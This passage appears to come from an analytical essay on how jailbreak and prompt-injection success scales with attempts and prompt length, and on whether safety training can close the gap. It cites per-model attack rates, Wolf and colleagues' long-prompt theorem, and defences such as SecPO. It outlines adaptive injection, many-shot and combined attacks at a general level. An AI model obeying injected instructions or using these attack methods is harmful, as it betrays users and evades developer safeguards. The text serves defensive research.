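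Even a strict ban doesn't protect the easiest requests. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, six attempts per request break 32% of requests. How useful Biroli's advice is therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If limits and bans keep that number low, a defender should first make the easiest requests harder to break, and a wide spread in difficulty is a weakness. If attackers can make tens of thousands of attempts, the hardest requests matter more.

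Bans can also lock out honest users. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Perez and Sharma report, an account that sends 6,000 ordinary requests could collect about three flags. A company therefore has to weigh an account's flags against how many requests it sends. None of the best-of-N experiments described so far included a ban, so the effect of bans on the curve is unknown. Bans are impossible for models whose weights are public, because an attacker can run those models privately.

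### Repeated attacks on the models of 2026

Much of the recent data on repeated attempts concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an AI agent reads. These data show how much a single-attempt test can miss, but the success rates aren't comparable with those for best-of-N jailbreaking, because the attacker is usually trying to hijack the agent's task rather than get an answer to a harmful question.

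VentureBeat reported attack success rates from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th. If all test scenarios had been equally hard and the attempts independent, attacks would have succeeded in practically every scenario within 200 attempts. Instead, they failed in 21% of scenarios without safeguards, which suggests that difficulty varied widely, as in best-of-N. Safeguards doubled that share to 43%, but we can't tell from a single attempt budget whether they changed the slope.

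The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. This is a strong result, but an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt would still have an 82% chance of failing all 200.

Later Claude models did better on a different test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic introduced in July (*System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, had a rate of 2.8%. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But 15 attempts is a small number, and the examples above show that a low success rate after so few is weak evidence of a low rate after many more.

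Some tests let the attacker learn from failures, which breaks another assumption of the theorem. In a contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams tried to get hidden instructions past several detectors. Teams that succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against a text classifier and 506 times against a language-model judge. These averages leave out every team that never succeeded, and the numbers varied so widely between teams that the averages describe few of them well. They still suggest that an attacker may need several times as many attempts against one detector as against another.

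*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Each attack began with a hidden instruction, usually taken from a real website. After each failure, a language model rewrote the instruction using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all.

| Agent's model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Within 64, for goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
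| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

*Success rate of the adaptive attack, rounded, from BrowseSafe++. The last column covers only goals that require a change to files, messages or other application data.*

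The attack success rate on the first attempt barely predicts the rate after 64 attempts. First attempts succeeded less than 1% of the time against both Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5, but after 64 attempts the success rates against the two models differed by 30 percentage points. First attempts succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 5 than against either of them, yet it was by far the most resistant model after 64.

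These curves differ from best-of-N curves because each attempt builds on earlier ones. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, success rose from 4% on the first attempt to 79% within eight. Eight independent attempts with an average success rate of 4% would have succeeded on at most 28% of tasks. The rise therefore reflects how quickly the attacker improved as well as how difficulty varied between tasks, and neither the left-tail theorem nor a fitted best-of-N slope applies to it.

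The team also protected Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a small detector trained on the benchmark. The detector reduced attack success from 4.0% to 1.4% on the first attempt, from 79% to 60% within eight attempts, and from 94% to 84% within 64. By interpolation, the unprotected agent reached 84% after about 13 attempts, so the attacker needed roughly five times as many attempts to reach the same success rate against the detector. The detector also blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%.

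## Could enough added training data close the gap?

Whether raising the intercept closes the gap depends on the developer's goal. It can make attacks fail within a fixed budget, such as the longest prompt a model accepts or the number of attempts an attacker can pay for, but it cannot make them fail at every budget. If the line keeps sloping down with no floor, a large enough budget makes up for any starting height.

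### Protection up to a fixed budget

Claude 2.0's results suggest how far the line would have to rise. At about 340 tokens per example, a million-token prompt holds around 2,900 examples. If the slope stays at 0.08, raising the line by 60% would make that prompt no more effective than eight examples were before the added training. With eight examples, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. A ten-million-token prompt would require a rise of 93%. Both figures assume that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a fixed answer still tracks the attack's actual success rate after training.

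Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for models with a limited prompt length, but they doubt that it would last, because an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining attacks. In the best-of-N experiments, adding a many-shot prompt cut the number of attempts needed about 28-fold, enough to cancel a defence that divides every request's success probability by 28. A developer who wants protection up to a fixed attack budget therefore has to measure that protection against the strongest available combination of attacks.

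Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that developers should aim for this kind of protection rather than perfect robustness. They borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. The paper measures that effort in computing operations and compares models by how many an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of requests.

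More training doesn't always increase the computation an attack needs. One study tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with an attack that wraps each request in ready-made templates. To succeed on half of the requests, the attack needed 9 trillion operations on the base model and 52 trillion after supervised fine-tuning. That fell to 41 trillion after training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 26 trillion after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later stages had other goals besides safety, which may be why they undid some of the protection.

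Safety training also had mixed effects. Extra reinforcement learning for safety made Qwen3 4B harder to break with the templates and with an attack that rewrites requests. But an attack that computes a string from the model's internals succeeded on 67% of requests within ten steps, up from 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed at most ten queries per request, so these figures are weak evidence about larger query budgets.

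### The pessimistic argument

The case against ever closing the gap at every budget has three premises:

1. Training on more of the same data raises the intercept but doesn't change the slope.
2. The many-shot slope comes from general in-context learning, and the best-of-N slope comes from the spread of difficulty among requests. More safety data leaves both as they are.
3. The lines stay straight beyond the budgets that researchers have tested.

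If all three premises are true, more of the same data can't make the attacks fail at every budget. The evidence only partly supports each one.

The best evidence that training does not change the slope comes from Claude 2.0, and the fine-tuning experiment on Llama 3.1 8B contradicts that evidence. Even for Claude, a slope that held steady through a billion tokens of training could still change with more. Arora and colleagues' small artificial models show how this might happen. When they fine-tuned these models on one of five text generators, the prior over the generators stayed fairly even at first, then shifted abruptly to the favoured generator once the amount of data passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Below that threshold, the extra data would have seemed to do very little. Since the prior changed and not the slope, this result shows only that training can have sudden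 effects.

Anil and colleagues are cautious about the source of the many-shot slope, writing only that protecting a model "may prove challenging" if the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. The fine-tuned Llama model suggests that the attack can be separated at least partly from ordinary in-context learning.

The comparison of two Qwen models in *Escaping Alignment* suggests that training can change how much requests vary in difficulty, so the premise is only partly right for best-of-N. Flattening the curve requires training that reduces small success probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. Training on successful attacks, the obvious way to collect data, may do the reverse, because most of the examples will come from the easiest requests.

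Suppose such training lowers every single-attempt success probability above 1% to 1% and leaves the others unchanged. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, first-attempt success falls from 9.1% to 0.8%, and success within 100 attempts falls from 74% to 51%. Success within 1,000 attempts stays at 89%, because the requests that still haven't been jailbroken by then are ones the training didn't change. Real training would probably generalise to some requests that were already below 1%, but the example shows why a developer should check which requests the new data protects.

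The third premise concerns attack budgets that nobody has tested, and a fitted curve can't establish what happens there. A short many-shot test can miss a floor, and for best-of-N, even the slope between 100 and 10,000 attempts is in dispute. Biroli writes in *Escaping Alignment* that the few hundred requests in his dataset limit most of his fits, and that breaking the remaining requests would take more computing power than he had. Reassuring results are uncertain too, since a line that is flat up to 48 shots doesn't prove that the attack fails at every length.

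### A theorem about long prompts

No experiment can settle what happens at every budget, so a proof would be valuable. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) offers one for long prompts. The theorem requires stronger conditions than its popular version, in which a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that still has nonzero probability after training.

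Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good). They then make three assumptions:

1. The model's distribution over text is a mixture, P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is greater than zero.
2. P₋ stays bad whatever the prompt. Its expected score is never above some negative number γ.
3. The two components stay distinguishable. In text generated by P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average of more than β on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

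Under these assumptions, for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)·(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof uses a prompt made of text from P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the model is in its bad component by about e^β, so the length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. As in the Bayesian law, reducing α by a given factor only adds a fixed amount to the prompt length, which is bad for the defender. With α at 1 in 10 trillion, β at 10 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 3.4 sentences. Making α a million times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences.

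These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. They couldn't extract the components from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in place of P₋. Text from that copy made the chat version of Llama 2 13B disagreeable within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. They found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the model before safety training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to select, though the team only conjectures this.

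An instruction to behave well, placed before the attack, helps only in proportion to its length. Generating n answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by (log n)/β sentences. If β is 10, choosing from 1,000 answers adds about 0.7 of a sentence.

The popular version of the theorem leaves out how much the mixture assumption requires. For α to be above zero, the model must give every long run of bad text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time, whatever the prompt contains, can fail this requirement. Its probability of an unbroken run of harmful answers shrinks a hundredfold with each one, so no fixed α is small enough, and the theorem doesn't apply. No prompt could make this model more likely to answer harmfully, even though harmful answers always have some probability. But a best-of-N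 attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding against it within 100 attempts. For repeated attempts, the popular version is true without the theorem, because an attacker with any fixed chance above zero will eventually succeed.

Training could also weaken the third assumption. If a model learns that a long series of compliant answers is often followed by a refusal, as in the data that Ackerman and Panickssery used, further compliant answers become weaker evidence of how it should respond next. In the theorem's terms, the examples distinguish less and less between the two components. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to the case where β shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, but they note that the required length may then no longer be logarithmic in 1/α.

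Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so the theorem is no threat if the prompt it requires doesn't fit. Wolf and colleagues note that limited prompt lengths "may serve as guardrails in theory". Whether they do depends on how quickly evidence accumulates from shot to shot. If each shot multiplies the odds of the harmful task by 1.2, 2,900 shots overcome prior odds of about 1 in 10^230, which is lower than any plausible amount of training could push them. Under the slower law from Bigelow and colleagues, with the constants used earlier (α = 0.5 and γ = 1), the same number of shots overcomes prior odds of only about 1 in 10^23.

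### Missing examples or remaining abilities

The disagreement about training data is about why refusal fails. It may fail because the training data lacks relevant examples. Models learn to refuse from short conversations, and a prompt with hundreds of compliant answers is unlike anything they were trained on. Alternatively, training may teach the model to prefer refusing but leave intact its ability to comply and to learn compliance from its prompt. Training would then only lower the starting probability of compliance.

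These explanations make different predictions:

| Experiment | If examples are missing | If refusal is a preference over remaining abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more short attacks of the same kind | The benefit soon runs out | The line keeps rising, with the same slope |
| Train on longer and more varied attacks | The slope flattens, at least up to the lengths in training | The line rises, with the same slope |
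| Briefly fine-tune the protected model on harmful answers | The old behaviour returns slowly | The old behaviour returns quickly |

Neither explanation fits both of the main fine-tuning results. Training on attacks with up to ten examples didn't flatten Claude 2.0's line even within that range, where examples were plentiful, which counts against the missing-examples explanation. But Llama 3.1 8B's line did flatten, even for harmful questions from outside the training data. We wouldn't expect that if training had added a preference and left the model's abilities intact. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that training on longer attacks would fix any weakness that appears at longer lengths, but they did not test this.

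Under the missing-examples explanation, training attacks don't have to be as long as real ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* found that training on short computed strings protects against much longer ones. The practical reason for using short strings was that long ones take a great deal of memory and time to generate. Many-shot attacks are easier to lengthen, since a developer can join more dialogues, but training on them still takes a lot of compute.

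The third experiment in the table would be the most direct test of whether the abilities remain. Ackerman and Panickssery warn that anyone with a model's weights can undo its safety fine-tuning, which suggests that the abilities do remain, but we would still need to measure how much fine-tuning it would take to restore them. A researcher could take a model with a flattened line, fine-tune it on a few harmful answers, and measure whether the original slope returns or only the original height. If a few answers restored both, the training would have suppressed the ability to learn harmful behaviour without removing it.

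Both explanations could be partly true. A preference might stop an attack if the training covers enough of the situations that would otherwise override it.

### SecPO and stronger training attacks

The best recent evidence that training can make a model much more robust comes from work on prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence that fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Meta-SecAlign works well against fixed attacks, but attacks that adapt to the model succeed around 90% of the time.

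Meta-SecAlign trains on simple injected instructions, and one of the team's two changes was to replace these with stronger ones. For each training example, an attacking model proposed eight candidate instructions in each of 30 rounds, using feedback on how the model under training had responded, and the team added the best of the 240 to the training data. This is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks found by searching for its weaknesses.

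SecPO also changes the training objective. Meta-SecAlign rewards the safe response over the unsafe one and penalizes the new model for moving too far from the original model's behaviour on the same injected document. But the original model obeys injected instructions, so the penalty helps preserve the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. SecPO instead compares the new model's behaviour with the original model's response to the document without the injection.

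| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| With stronger training attacks | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| With stronger attacks and the new objective | 12.3% | 13.3% |

*Success of an adaptive search attack within 800 attempts, from Chen and colleagues.*

Average success across three adaptive attacks fell from 92.6% to 9.2% on the Qwen model and from 89.6% to 10.5% on the Llama model, while performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. The protection extended beyond what the training examples covered. The test attacks used different methods from the training attacks, and none of the attacks that used instructions written on images succeeded within 1,600 attempts, although the training data was all text.

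These gains came from better attacks in the training data, not more examples. Chen and colleagues used the stronger attacks in another group's training method and kept the rest of the dataset, including its size, the same. Attack success within 800 attempts fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. This fits Anil and colleagues' suggestion that qualitative changes to fine-tuning might work where more of the same had not.

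On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the attack succeeded on 78.8% of 80 cases with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. Among successful attacks, the average number of attempts rose from 109 to 227 and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages exclude cases where all 800 attempts failed, so they understate how much harder the typical attack became.

Chen and colleagues report success at fixed budgets of 10, 800 or 1,600 attempts, but they don't plot success against attempts or estimate a slope. The median number of attempts among successful attacks gives a rough second point. In the agent test, seven attacks succeeded against SecPO, with a median of 96 attempts, so the success rate was about 5% after 96 attempts and 9% after 800. Against Meta-SecAlign, it was about 40% after 53 attempts and 79% after 800. Success was therefore still rising against both, but seven successes against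 SecPO are too few to estimate a slope. The attack also adjusts later attempts based on earlier failures, so even a complete curve wouldn't be comparable with a best-of-N curve.

SecPO was not designed for jailbreaks. Its objective requires a clean version of every input, which exists for a document with an injected instruction but not for a plain harmful request. For many-shot jailbreaking, the clean version could be the final request without the examples. Training a model to respond the same way to both would aim for a slope of zero, where adding examples doesn't raise attack success. The training would have to exclude harmless examples, or the model would stop learning from examples in its prompt. For best-of-N, the clean version could be the unaltered request. That might remove the advantage of random alterations, but an attacker could still repeat the request until the model gave an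 unlikely harmful response.

### The defender's exchange rate

Measurements give a fairly good estimate of how much an attack gains from each doubling of shots or attempts. To judge whether added data can protect a model against attacks up to a fixed budget, a developer also needs to know how much the intercept rises with each doubling of training data.

Suppose, as a simple assumption, that every tenfold increase in data raises the many-shot intercept by the same percentage, while the slope stays at 0.08. The consequences depend enormously on that percentage:

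| Rise in intercept from ten times the data | Shots the attacker then needs | Data needed for a 60% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 times as many | 4 billion times as much |
| 20% | 10 times as many | 380 times as much |
| 45% | 100 times as many | 18 times as much |

*Illustrative values. A 60% rise would make a million-token attack on Claude 2.0 about as weak as eight shots were originally.*

At 20%, ten times as much data forces the attacker to use ten times as many shots. At 5%, adding data won't be enough on its own. At 45%, it might be practical to protect against a million-token prompt. The published results don't show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

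The closest measurement uses computing power instead of data. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, repeatedly trained models on attacks found against them and measured how much compute an attacker then needed for a 2% success rate. On a spam-detection task, doubling the compute used for this training increased the compute the attacker needed, but less than doubled it, at every model size tested. If the relation were a power law with an exponent of 0.5, for example, using a hundred times as much compute for defence would mean the attacker needed only ten times as much.

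This doesn't necessarily mean that defenders lose, because a developer trains a model once, whereas the attacker in these experiments has to spend compute on each input. Howe and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, although they used more compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the team suggests it could eventually disappear. Most of their tests involved classifying text with computed strings attached, so the rate may be quite different for jailbreaks that use long prompts or random alterations.

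*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) includes a small test that varied the amount of training data for models that send each token through only some of their internal sub-networks. Training on 25% to 50% of the available jailbreak examples generally protected two such models about as well as training on all of them. If that holds more widely, the benefit of adding more examples of the same kind shrinks quickly, and assuming a constant percentage gain per tenfold increase would be too optimistic. The test measured how harmless the models' responses were under several attacks but didn't vary the attack budget, so the extra data could still have changed the power law's intercept or slope, which the test didn't measure.

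Anil and colleagues came close to measuring how fast the intercept rises with added training data in many-shot jailbreaking. Their chart of supervised training on the attack has lines for 0, 134 million, 268 million, 536 million and 1,073 million tokens. Fitting the intercept against the number of tokens would give a first estimate of that rate. All the lines in their charts of targeted training lie between NLLs of roughly 250 and 330, so the intercept can't have risen by much more than a third in total. To find out whether variety matters more than quantity, a researcher would need to repeat the training with longer and more varied attacks at the same token counts, and test each version against combined attacks as well as plain ones.
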